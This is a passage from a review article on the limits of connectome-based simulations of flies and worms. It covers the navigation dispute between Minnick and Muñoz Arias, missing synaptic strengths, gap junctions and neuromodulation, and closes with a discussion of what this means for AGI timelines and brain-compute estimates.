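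These swaps also changed how much excitation and inhibition each motor neuron received, which might have caused the drop in score. The team repeated the experiment with swaps that kept these amounts nearly constant. The score fell by less than the team had required in advance, but the new swaps moved only about half as much input between opposing groups as the original ones. A further version moved as much input as the original and again brought the score below zero in both connectomes. MaleCNS met every criterion set in advance, while MANC narrowly missed one and also lost too many active motor neurons.

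Muñoz Arias reports that the leg rhythm almost disappeared when synapse counts were shuffled, which seems to contradict the finding about rhythm. But Muñoz Arias tested each connectome's shuffled versions at only one level of command, chosen because the real network produced a rhythm there, whereas Guan and colleagues searched for the best settings for each network. Random wiring may often be able to produce a rhythm, but only at different settings from the real wiring.

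Guan's result is about a model, not a living fly. In earlier simulations, treating glutamate as excitatory removed the real wiring's advantage over some of the stricter rewired networks. The coordinated rhythm was also slow, at 2 to 4 cycles a second in MaleCNS and about one in MANC, whereas a fly's legs step about 11 times a second. The model lacks sensory feedback from the legs, which might account for some of the difference.

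### From the senses to the legs

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated all of BANC with Shiu's equations and parameters. Their network has 172,433 cells because they kept every cell in the list of connections, including 6,404 that aren't labelled as neurons.

Before adding a body, they tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know. In each test they activated one group of neurons and recorded how a target responded. To pass, a pathway had to produce a response above a threshold set in advance, lose more than half of it in a rewired network, and match what happens in the animal. Seven pathways passed:

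- Sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, and bitter-sensing neurons suppressed its response to sugar.
- Neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, which triggers an escape jump. This worked with one type of detector and with two types together.
- Two types of steering neuron activated the legs more on one side than on the other.
- A type of neuron that starts grooming activated the front legs.

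Some of these passes are less impressive than they sound. At the highest rate of sugar input, MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second, compared with 91 times a second at the same input rate when Muñoz Arias reran Shiu's original model of FlyWire. The steering neurons passed because they increased activity in the legs on their own side. In the simulated body, this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

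In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses. Several of the pathways that failed supplied far less than that, or depended on things a connectome doesn't record, such as electrical connections between neurons.

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly and placed it in nine arenas, with 32 odour sources among walls. They simulated 20 flies that differed only in their random input and starting conditions. The flies reached 95% of the sources on average. With a rewired network that kept the strength and sign of each neuron's connections, they reached 18%.

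In another test, the researchers recorded the fly's leg commands and replayed them from a slightly rotated starting position. The replayed fly could not respond to what it sensed and reached 2% of the sources, while a fly with working senses reached 94% from the same position. Minnick and colleagues concluded that "navigation needs the measured wiring and sensory feedback". The experiment seemed to avoid the sphinx's problem, because nobody had trained a decoder and the real wiring had done far better than the rewired version.

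### Reflexes without walking

Muñoz Arias got a more mixed result in November. The project put both BANC and MaleCNS into simulated bodies and labelled every part an engineer had to add because the wiring did not supply it.

Several simple responses came from the wiring alone. Sugar made the simulated fly extend its proboscis in all ten trials, five with each connectome. The proboscis motor neuron MN9 fell silent when Muñoz Arias redirected connections across the whole nervous system, and fired little or not at all when only the synapse counts were shuffled. It kept firing when connections moved only between neurons of the same type. Feeding in this model therefore depends on which types connect and how strongly, but not on which individual neurons within those types are connected.

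The legs also resisted a push by reflex. Muñoz Arias replaced the simulated muscles with springs, electric motors and mixtures of the two, and the reflex persisted in 39 of 40 combinations of connectome and muscle settings. The reflex is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one muscle model.

But the wiring never kept the body upright. With all six legs on the ground, the two front legs usually alternated, but the fly moved on average only 1.5 legs at a time and tipped over. This failure is consistent with Guan's result, which concerns opposing muscles within one leg, because walking also requires the six legs to work together.

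Flight failed in a similar way. Activity in the motor neurons could make the wings beat and lift the body, but in free flight the fly tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. When Muñoz Arias added a flight controller that other researchers had trained, the fly stayed in the air and the connectome could steer it. Activating a descending neuron called DNa04 on one side turned the fly towards that side at about 400 degrees a second. As in Eon's fly, the wiring gave sensible commands to a controller already trained to move.

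The two connectomes did not always produce the same result. An approaching disc triggered a take-off signal in MaleCNS but never in BANC. Part of the visual system in BANC is incomplete, so the discrepancy may come from missing data rather than a difference between the two animals.

### The dispute over navigation

The most important part of Muñoz Arias for interpreting the other studies is a rebuild of Minnick's odour experiment. It concerns how the fly steered. Minnick's program compares the odour on the two sides of the head to get a number e between −1 and 1. It also calculates a "valence" v from the output neurons of the mushroom body. This is the number of spikes from neurons that make flies approach an odour, minus the number from those that make flies avoid it, divided by a constant. If v is positive, the program multiplies the size of the steps on the side with more odour by

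1 − 0.8|e|v,

but never by less than 0.3. Smaller steps on that side turn the fly towards the odour.

In the intact network, v is about 1.41. When one side has clearly more odour, |e| is 1 and the formula gives a multiplier of −0.13. The program uses 0.3 instead, and the fly turns sharply. In the rewired network, v averages 0.11, so the multiplier is 0.91 and the fly hardly turns.

So the hand-written rule, not the network, locates the odour. The rule multiplies the relative difference between the two sides by 500, so a difference of only 1% makes |e| almost exactly 1. In a separate test by Muñoz Arias without this rule, neither connectome could steer the fly towards an odour source 15 millimetres away, where the concentrations at the two antennae differed by less than 1%.

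The network affects the odour rule only through v, which probably changed so little that it acted more like a fixed setting than a response to an odour. In the intact runs, the output neurons of the mushroom body fired an average of about 154 spikes per step, and this average varied by less than 1% from run to run.

Minnick and colleagues say much of this themselves. In their discussion, they describe both rules connecting the network to the body as hand-written, and say that the experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn. In a simpler arena with three odour sources, they had fixed v at 1.44 in the rewired fly, which raised its average from 0.10 sources to 2.55.

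Their learning experiment uses the same rule. They let some connections in the mushroom body weaken whenever a reinforcement signal representing dopamine was on. Before training, all 20 flies reached the odour. Afterwards none did, because v had become negative and the rule turned them away. In the unmodified network, the signal had almost the same effect when there was no odour. Learning depended on the odour only after the researchers cut one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength.

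The table shows how many of the 32 odour sources the flies reached in BANC, on average, in the original experiment and in the rebuild.

| Condition | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 30.25 | 22.8 |
| Rewired network | 5.80 | 6.2 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.20 | 1.9 |
| Intact network, odour rule switched off | not tested | 1.9 |
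| Intact network, v fixed at 1 | not tested | 23.5 |
| Rewired network, v fixed at 1 | not tested | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed, v fixed at 1 | not tested | 24.8 |

With the odour rule switched off, the intact fly did no better than a random walk, although its network still produced the full valence. With v fixed at 1, the rewired network did about as well as the intact one, and a fly without a working mushroom body did slightly better than either.

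Muñoz Arias is right that the rule produced the navigation. Minnick's replay test doesn't count against this, because replaying old commands also stops the rule from responding to the odour. The mushroom body's real wiring did contribute a strong approach signal, where rewired networks gave a weak one, but that signal is only a small part of what finding food requires.

Minnick and colleagues found better evidence that the wiring can steer when they switched off every steering rule. Activating DNa01 on one side turned the simulated fly toward that side, as it does in real flies, by 116 degrees for the left and 150 degrees for the right. Rewired networks turned left whichever side was activated.

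The rebuild reached 71% of the sources and the original reached 95%, so the rebuild missed Muñoz Arias's own requirement of coming within 15 percentage points. The original description left out details such as the exact layout of the arenas, which may explain the difference. The shuffled MaleCNS networks beat the real one by 23.6 sources to 19.7, but this comparison means little because Muñoz Arias had rescaled v separately for each MaleCNS network, which gave the shuffled ones a large valence almost automatically. The comparison with v fixed is much stronger evidence, especially since Minnick's own test in the simpler arena agrees with it.

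Minnick and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply or a revised version yet. They could settle most of the dispute by fixing v in their nine arenas and comparing the intact and rewired networks again.

Muñoz Arias also tested the fly in the nine arenas without any odour rule, so that it could steer only through its descending neurons. It reached 5.0 of the 32 sources with BANC and 3.9 with MaleCNS. It did about as well when it replayed its own recorded movements and ignored its senses.

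## What a faithful fly emulation still lacks

A simulated fly that falls over or can't find food may still have the right wiring, because modellers have to choose values that the connectome doesn't record, and the same network can behave very differently depending on those values.

### One wiring diagram, two behaviours

Two neurons are enough to show this. Suppose each inhibits the other with strength w, and each also receives a constant excitatory input of 1. Their activities x and y change as follows:

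dx/dt = −x + max(0, 1 − wy)

dy/dt = −y + max(0, 1 − wx)

The terms −x and −y make activity fade, and max(0, …) means inhibition can cancel a neuron's input but not push it below zero.

If both neurons settle at the same level, then x = 1 − wx, so x = 1/(1 + w). With w = 0.8 this level is about 0.56, and the neurons reach it from any starting point. With w = 1.2 it is about 0.45, but the neurons don't stay there. As long as neither is fully inhibited, the difference between them, d = x − y, obeys

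dd/dt = (w − 1)d.

Any difference between the two neurons shrinks when w = 0.8 but grows when w = 1.2, because the slightly more active neuron then inhibits its partner more than its partner inhibits it. The difference grows until one neuron reaches 1 and the other falls silent.

So in the weaker circuit (w = 0.8) both neurons stay equally active, while in the stronger one (w = 1.2) one neuron stays active and keeps the other silent. A diagram of the connections would look identical for both circuits, and synapse counts would distinguish them only if we also knew how strongly each synapse acts. The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 is well within modellers' uncertainty, since Muñoz Arias made each synapse about a third weaker in one fly connectome than in another. The neurons' constant inputs are also unknown, and they matter too. Even with w = 0.8, lowering the second neuron's input from 1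 to 0.7 silences it.

### What a few recordings add

Recording just one of these neurons would help a lot. If x settles at 0.56, w must be 0.8, and y must also be 0.56. If x settles at 1, w could be 1.2 or 5, but y must be silent either way. So someone who knows the wiring can sometimes predict an unrecorded neuron's activity without working out every missing number.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how well this works in larger networks. They used a simulated "teacher" network to represent a brain with a known connectome. They gave a "student" network the same connections but not the teacher's single-neuron properties, such as how steeply each neuron's output rises with its input. Then they trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and checked its predictions for the others.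 Two of the teachers had wiring from real fly connectomes, one from a larval circuit that controls movement and one from the system that tracks the adult's heading.

With the connectome, recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the activity of the rest well above chance. Without it, the predictions failed. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the size of the network. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is always some mixture of five patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons can be enough to identify the mixture.

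This is encouraging for fly modellers, but the test was easier than the real problem. The student had exactly the right connections, whereas a real connectome has missing synapses and some wrong signs. A system that tracks heading also has fairly simple activity. A whole brain that controls feeding, courtship and fighting presumably has many more activity patterns, so modelling it would require more recordings. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, by the same researchers, concludes that without any recordings, a connectome often does not determine a network's activity, even when the network's task is known.

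### Strengths, gap junctions and signs

Fly models already show what goes wrong when this information is missing, and synaptic strength is the most basic example. Minnick and colleagues and Muñoz Arias both ran BANC with the strength per synapse that Shiu and colleagues had chosen for FlyWire. When sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded at about half its original rate in Muñoz Arias's version and not at all in Minnick's. The two versions contained 41.8 million and 35.7 million synapses, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Modelling such a fragile response reliably requires measured strengths, but electron microscope images reveal little about the receptors that help determine them.

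The choice of neuron model can matter just as much. When Muñoz Arias simulated the leg circuits with spiking neurons, at most 5% of 4,320 runs produced a rhythm. When the simulation instead used smoothly varying firing rates and a smooth command from the brain, the same wiring produced a rhythm in about five of the six legs in MaleCNS and three in BANC.

Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, cause a different kind of failure. At a chemical synapse, one neuron has to release a transmitter before the other responds. At a gap junction, current flows straight from one cell into the other in proportion to the difference between their voltages:

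I = g(V₁ − V₂),

where g is the conductance of the junction. Present fly connectomes mostly lack these connections.

A fly's escape jump depends on gap junctions, through which the giant fibre mainly excites the motor neuron of the jump muscle. In BANC, the giant fibre makes only 13 chemical synapses onto this motor neuron, counting both sides of the body, which is 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In Minnick's model, the motor neuron therefore never responded to the giant fibre. The researchers then added an artificial connection on each side. The motor neuron began to respond when this connection was as strong as about 100 synapses, and fired once for every giant fibre spike at about 200.

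After Muñoz Arias made a similar repair, the jump neuron fired 0.2 milliseconds after each giant-fibre spike, close to the 0.3 milliseconds in real flies. But the flight-muscle motor neurons still responded to at most half the spikes in MaleCNS and to none in BANC. These repairs were possible only because biologists had already studied the escape circuit in living flies, and nobody would know which connection to add in a less-studied circuit.

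Even a connection that appears in the diagram can have the wrong sign. Flies have two APL neurons, one on each side of the brain, which inhibit the neurons used to remember smells. The software that predicts transmitters for BANC labelled both APL neurons as releasing acetylcholine, so in Minnick's model they excite those neurons instead, through 22,926 synapses. BANC's own annotations list the correct transmitter, GABA, as experimentally verified, so this mistake is easy to fix, but there is no such check for neurons whose transmitter nobody has tested.

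### An odour code that doesn't switch off

The wrong sign of the APL neuron is part of a larger problem with smell. Receptor neurons of the same type send their signals to the same glomerulus, a small cluster in the antennal lobe, near the front of the brain. Projection neurons carry the signals from there to the mushroom body, where 4,504 Kenyon cells represent the odour. In a real fly, only 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to a given odour. Different odours therefore activate mostly different cells, and the fly can learn that one smell is dangerous without avoiding every other.

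In Minnick's model, each odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells. For two odours with no glomeruli in common, the most active 5% of cells were 90% the same. Silencing the APL cell labelled in the dataset reduced the active share only to 61%, so that cell's wrong sign was not the main cause of the widespread activity.

Most of the problem came from 105 local neurons in the antennal lobe that release acetylcholine. These neurons and the projection neurons excite each other in a loop. When the network started silent and received no input, no Kenyon cells fired. But a weak input switched the loop on, and about 67% of Kenyon cells kept firing after the input ended. Without input, the network could therefore be either silent or very active, much as either neuron could win in the two-neuron circuit with w = 1.2.

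For their learning experiment, Minnick and colleagues had to repair this loop by cutting the strength of the local neurons' synapses onto the projection neurons to 15%. The typical share of active Kenyon cells across eight odours then fell to 6.8%. Making every local neuron inhibitory silenced too many Kenyon cells, leaving only 1.4% active. Muñoz Arias had to remove a pathway in the antennal lobe and correct one sign, because about 7,900 neurons in BANC otherwise kept themselves active.

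After a repair like this, the realistic odour code no longer counts as a prediction from the wiring, since the researchers chose the 15% to produce it. The repair also doesn't show what is wrong. These synapses might be weak in a living fly, or the model might lack some inhibition that limits their effect there.

### Thirst, learning and a body

A connectome doesn't show what state the animal was in. Water makes a thirsty fly extend its proboscis. In Shiu's model, water-sensing neurons activate the proboscis motor neuron MN9, while in Minnick's they don't. Neither model's response can vary with thirst, just as the behavior of Eon's simulated fly couldn't vary with hunger. Hunger, mating and isolation also change real flies' behavior, partly through neuromodulators that alter how neurons respond without necessarily making them fire.

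Living brains also have constant background activity, while these models are silent until someone stimulates them. Minnick and colleagues tried adding random input to every neuron, about twice a second. In the silent network, the steering neuron DNa02 had turned the simulated body the wrong way. With background input, it reduced activity in the legs on its own side, as it seems to in real flies, although the effect narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But the same input made the feeding response to sugar, which the silent model had got right, too weak to pass its test.

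Learning is also missing, because a connectome records one fly's synapses at the moment of its death, but not the rules by which experience changes them. Minnick and colleagues had to write the rule for their learning experiment themselves. In the network with the dense odour code, training on one odour weakened the responses to that odour and to a different one equally, by 18 to 19%. After they repaired the code, the response to the trained odour fell by 31 to 36%, and the response to an odour that shared no glomeruli with it fell only 13 to 28% as much. A model therefore needs both a good learning rule and realistic activity for the rule to work on.

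The fly's body raises similar problems. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, point out that body models usually consist of rigid parts, without detailed muscles or sense organs, and that modellers often have to guess how strongly a command moves a joint. These guesses affect how the simulated fly moves. Muñoz Arias gave simulated legs the same walking controller and connectome but different motors. With BANC, the fly walked at 11.1 millimetres a second with simple motors and 4.6 with more realistic muscles. In flight, activating one more pair of the neurons that control wing movement widened the wing stroke by 23 to 49 degrees, compared with less than 2 degrees in a real fly, so the model's control of its wings was almost all-or-nothing. Control became more gradual when the simulation included halteres, the small organs that flies use to sense rotation.

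Simplifying the body can also make a result impossible to interpret. When Minnick and colleagues activated the neurons that make real flies walk backwards, leg motor neurons responded. But the program that connected these neurons to the body could produce only forward steps, so the experiment couldn't show whether the circuit had given the right command.

### A worm with 302 neurons

Size is probably not the main obstacle, since nobody has yet emulated the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work, listing about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Their map combined parts of several worms and, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, left a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly. Later teams have mapped the worm several more times, so it now has more connectomes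 than any other animal.

In 2011, OpenWorm began building a detailed simulation of a worm, from the ion channels in individual cells up to the moving body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it can reproduce basic crawling. But researchers had directly measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to estimate many others from similar channels in other animals. In the version the paper describes, signals also travelled only from the nervous system to the body, so the simulated worm couldn't respond to its own movements.

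BAAIWorm, published in 2024, does include this feedback. Its simulated worm uses 96 muscles to zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Each neuron consists of many small compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel, far more detail than in Shiu's fly model. But BAAIWorm includes only 136 neurons, 45% of the worm's total, and reproduces only this one kind of movement. The added detail also increased the number of values its designers had to estimate. They checked five neurons against electrical recordings, estimated the rest by grouping similar neurons, and adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity looked right.

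The strongest evidence that wiring isn't enough comes from an experiment on living worms. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording how others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They compared the responses with the predictions of a model based on the worm's connectome, including indirect routes between neurons.

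They scored the match with

R² = 1 − Σ(m − p)² / Σ(m − m̄)²,

where m is the measured response of a pair, p is the predicted response and m̄ is the average measured response. Perfect predictions score 1. Predicting the average for every pair scores 0. The connectome model scored below 0, even after the researchers scaled its predictions to fit as well as possible. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly, so the wiring was not useless, but the model was very poor at predicting how strongly.

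Wrong connection strengths and signs might have explained this, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measurements, using only connections in the connectome. The match improved but was still poor. They then tested mutant worms that can't properly release certain signalling chemicals, including neuropeptides, which spread between cells outside synapses. The mutants' responses matched the wiring better than normal worms' did, but still not well. Some of these chemical signals acted in less than a second, so modellers can't treat them only as a slow influence on mood or hunger.

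The experiment was limited because the worms couldn't move and their genetic modifications made them less active than normal. *C. elegans* also relies heavily on signals outside synapses, and many of its neurons don't seem to fire spikes at all, so wiring could be more informative in a fly. Shiu's predictions for the fly were right 91% of the time, but they were much easier to get right. Most concerned whether a strong pathway would have an effect, whereas Randi and colleagues tested the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, many only indirectly connected. So wiring can predict a fly's main reflexes well without predicting most of what its neurons do.

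### Nobody has recorded a whole brain

Researchers would like to supply the missing values by recording every neuron at once in a behaving animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously in enough detail to distinguish single spikes.

The larval zebrafish comes closest because its body is transparent and its brain has only about 100,000 neurons. Researchers genetically modify the fish so that its neurons glow more brightly when calcium enters them, which happens when they are active. One recording, released as the benchmark ZAPBench, covers more than 70,000 neurons for two hours, but at only about one picture a second, and a neuron could fire dozens of times between pictures. Newer sensors that respond to voltage can detect single spikes, at more than 200 pictures a second, but so far they have covered only a quarter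 to a third of the brain, in one fish. In both cases the fish's head was fixed in place, so it couldn't hunt or swim freely.

In the worm, one team recorded about 150 head neurons, or half the nervous system, while the animals crawled freely. The team took 1.7 images a second for 16 minutes per worm. Randi and colleagues covered 186 of the 188 head neurons, but only by combining data from many animals.

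The adult fly is harder to record than either. Air-filled breathing tubes run through its brain and distort the light, and many of its cell bodies are only 2 to 6 micrometres wide. One team removed the tubes surgically and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but the depth resolution was about 10 micrometres, too coarse to separate cells that small.

A model built from recordings alone would need an enormous amount of data to make up for not knowing how the brain works. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial networks that learned to predict worm neurons' activity from recordings of 284 worms, without a connectome. The networks' predictions were accurate for up to about 20 seconds, and extending that to roughly two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

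But if Beiran and Litwin-Kumar are right, combining a connectome with partial recordings could require far less data, and the 90% standard may be stricter than modellers need, at least for circuits with simple activity. Ideally, both kinds of data would come from the same animal, since two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, but such paired data are very rare. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025, researchers were working on a connectome of the ZAPBench fish, which would provide a much better test of this approach than a simulated teacher.

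### What would count as success

Zanichelli and colleagues base their minimal brain emulation on seven scales, each running from pure simulation to the most complete representation. The table shows both ends of each scale and where Shiu's fly model would fall, judging by the descriptions.

| What the scale measures | Least complete | Most complete | Shiu's fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Artificial or random | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Real connectome, with many synapses missing |
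| Neurons included | A small circuit | Nearly the whole body | Nearly the whole brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear | None |
| Detail of each neuron | Simple units without spikes | Many compartments | One compartment that spikes |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
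| Time | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds | Fast enough for spikes |

On these scales, Shiu's model is fairly advanced in wiring and number of neurons, but at the bottom for plasticity and neuromodulation. Minnick's model improves on it by adding the nerve cord and one simple kind of learning.

Zanichelli and colleagues give separate scales for a model's behaviour. The most demanding levels require a model to act correctly in situations it wasn't built or fitted for, to learn over a lifetime, and to reproduce an individual's character. Even genetically identical flies can differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and the difference can last for days, so an emulation of a particular fly should have that fly's bias. To check this, researchers would have to study the fly's behaviour before preserving its brain.

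Activating single neurons is a better test than watching the model walk, because the model must reproduce thousands of responses and a trained decoder can't compensate for errors in the simulated brain. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* tests a model of part of the worm's nervous system this way, stimulating its neurons one at a time and comparing the results with those of Randi and colleagues. Nobody has comparable measurements for the whole fly brain, and the field has no agreed standard for how close a match must be.

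Researchers also disagree about how much biological detail an emulation needs. The best evidence for simple models comes from Lappalainen and colleagues, who predicted the responses of many visual neurons with a network of very simple cells, wired according to the connectome and trained on a task. They argue that this method is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. The worm results are the best evidence that more detail is needed, since even fitted synaptic strengths did not predict the worm's responses well.

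In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) propose keeping only the mechanisms that matter for the question at hand. A model of motion detection, for instance, can leave out hunger. This is a sensible compromise for most brain models, but it doesn't settle how detailed an emulation must be, because an emulation is supposed to answer questions that nobody had in mind when building it.

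Experiments on existing models don't settle it either. Removing the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from BAAIWorm changed the network's activity and made the worm move forward less well. This shows that the model needs those parts, but it had been tuned with all of them present. A simpler model tuned without them from the start might have done just as well.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, build the most detailed models they can, and find out which details matter. For a fair test, researchers would refit the model each time they removed a detail, then check whether it still predicted the animal's responses to stimulation not used in the fitting. If a worm model without neuropeptides passed, fly modellers would have a good reason to try leaving them out too.

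## Does the difficulty of simulating a fly show that human-level AI is far off?

Nobody has emulated a fly, or even a worm with 302 neurons, so it may seem absurd to expect a machine that matches people any time soon. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. Nobody can faithfully emulate a fly.
2. A human mind is vastly more complex than a fly's.
3. Building human-level AI requires at least as much understanding as emulating a human brain would.
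4. So human-level AI is far off.

Nobody can emulate a fly today, but the conclusion that human-level AI is far off also depends on emulation improving slowly. Slow improvement is likely but not certain, because much of what modellers lack is data, which neuroscientists could collect faster with more money and better instruments.

The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. That difference matters a great deal for copying a brain, but it may matter much less for designing a machine that learns. In the comments on *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes says he thinks a column of human cortex does much the same calculation as a column of rat cortex. Human intelligence would still require many more columns, suitable connections between regions, and signals from older parts of the brain. But if he is right, most of the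 extra neurons repeat a design that rats already have.

So the argument depends mostly on the claim about understanding.

### Building a learner without understanding what it learns

One person can understand the basic procedure for training a language model, but nobody can read the enormous list of weights it produces and tell why the model gives a particular answer. When Anthropic's researchers looked for a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had the equivalent of a perfect connectome, with the exact strength of every connection. They still had to experiment on the model, much as neuroscientists experiment on animals. Their colleagues had built the model without first understanding how its weights produce its answers.

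Byrnes's argument relies on a similar distinction between a learning algorithm and the trained network it produces. An adult's cortex contains the results of decades of learning, and an emulation has to reproduce them. Someone building a learning machine needs only the learning algorithm and a suitable starting arrangement, because the machine learns the rest from experience.

Byrnes also argues that anything useful a brain circuit does must have an explanation people can understand. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so a circuit that helps them must do so because of those regularities. A programmer who knows the reason can write code that does the same job, even if the neurons do it in a strange way. Byrnes is most confident of this for the neocortex, where there should be a general reason why any trick improves predictions or the choice of actions. He is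 much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others. Evolution could keep such an instinct even if there is no simple account of what it is for.

Evolved mechanisms can work in strange ways. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit worked with only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. It also behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, because it relied on physical effects that designers normally ignore, possibly including electromagnetic coupling between components. An exact emulation would have to include those effects, but an engineer who only wanted a circuit for the same job could use more gates and ignore them.

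Byrnes acknowledges that many neuroscientists, including some who know far more than he does, expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He thinks that is probably true of understanding every calculation the brain does and how neurons carry it out, but he thinks building AGI requires much less understanding.

### The missing algorithm could be in the missing details

The best reply to Byrnes is that the brain's learning algorithm may itself depend on details nobody has measured. Fly connectomes don't include the learning rule, and the worm experiments found chemical signals that no wiring diagram shows. If people learn efficiently because of such a process, copying it poses much the same problem for engineers as emulating a brain.

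Byrnes's argument about usefulness leaves open the possibility that a good explanation of the algorithm exists but engineers can't find it without the missing measurements. Thompson's circuit can also support the view that such measurements might be needed. Someone who had to do the job with only 37 gates would have needed to know about the physical effects, which a diagram of the gates wouldn't have shown.

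Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who is confident that a machine could match the human mind with less computation than a brain uses, allows for surprises of this sort. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he says it would be typical of how the world works if fast molecular interactions inside neurons turned out to be important. His example concerns long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses through use.

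But missing details are an obstacle only if engineers need the brain's own algorithm. Gradient descent has already produced systems that solve research-level mathematics problems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, without anyone discovering how a fly's synapses learn. The claim about understanding is therefore false for a wide range of intellectual work. It could still be true of particular abilities, most plausibly learning continually from little data. Showing this would require evidence that other methods stop improving at such an ability and that a biological mechanism solves the problem, and the difficulty of emulating a fly does not show either.

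### Plans that depend on copying a brain

The difficulty of simulating a fly is much better evidence about whole brain emulation. Some people hope that emulations will be the first human-level AI, or a safer kind, because a copy of a trusted person might keep that person's values. Emulation would use the same method as fly modelling, and if that method can't yet reproduce a fly, nobody should rely on it to reproduce a person.

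A human emulation would need everything that fly models lack. It would also have to preserve an individual's memories and character, a stricter requirement than behaving like a typical member of the species. Byrnes doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough for a copy to feel like the same person and keep the same personality, and he expects AGI to arrive before human emulation does.

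Successfully simulating a fly would support these plans by showing that the method can work. It would change expectations for transformers far less, since they don't depend on that method.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

People can also use the brain as a yardstick for AI without copying it, by estimating how much computation it does and when computers will be able to do as much.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an estimate of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He worked out how much computation a machine would need to do the job of the retina, the part of the nervous system whose processing scientists understood best, and scaled it up to the whole brain. This gave about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers did reach it by then, but human-level AI had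 not followed. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure.

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of making the estimate for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. One of them counts the signals that pass through synapses. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, the lowest and highest totals are

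10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. As a rough check, Shiu's fly model needs about 10¹⁰ operations a second, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Multiplying the two gives 6 × 10¹⁵, which is within Carlsmith's range. The agreement may be partly luck, since the fly figure depends heavily on the time step the programmers chose and human neurons have many more synapses than fly neurons.

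In Marr's terms, Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the retina's job, while counting synapses estimates the computing power needed to imitate its physical implementation. Neither method shows how much a different algorithm would need to do the same job. The estimates are also too uncertain to give a precise date. If computing power grows 100-fold every ten years, as Sutton assumes, the difference between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ is 20 years of progress.

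The fly also shows that enough computing power doesn't guarantee success. A single graphics processor can do thousands of times more arithmetic than Shiu's model needs, but nobody has built an artificial fly as capable as a real one. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that if engineers could easily turn brain-sized computing power into brain-like abilities, supercomputers should already have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility.

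### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned estimates of this kind into a detailed forecast in 2020. Epoch AI explains that her framework treats computation as the main bottleneck in AI. She forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method was roughly this:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology, or "anchors".
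2. Reduce the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Predict the largest training run anyone could afford each year, from trends in spending and the price of computation.
4. Find the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The table gives the typical requirement for each anchor.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations needed with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
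| Lifetime | One person's brain activity up to adulthood | 10²⁸ |
| Short tasks | A brain-sized network trained on tasks of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium tasks | A brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long tasks | A brain-sized network trained on tasks of months or years | 10³⁸ |
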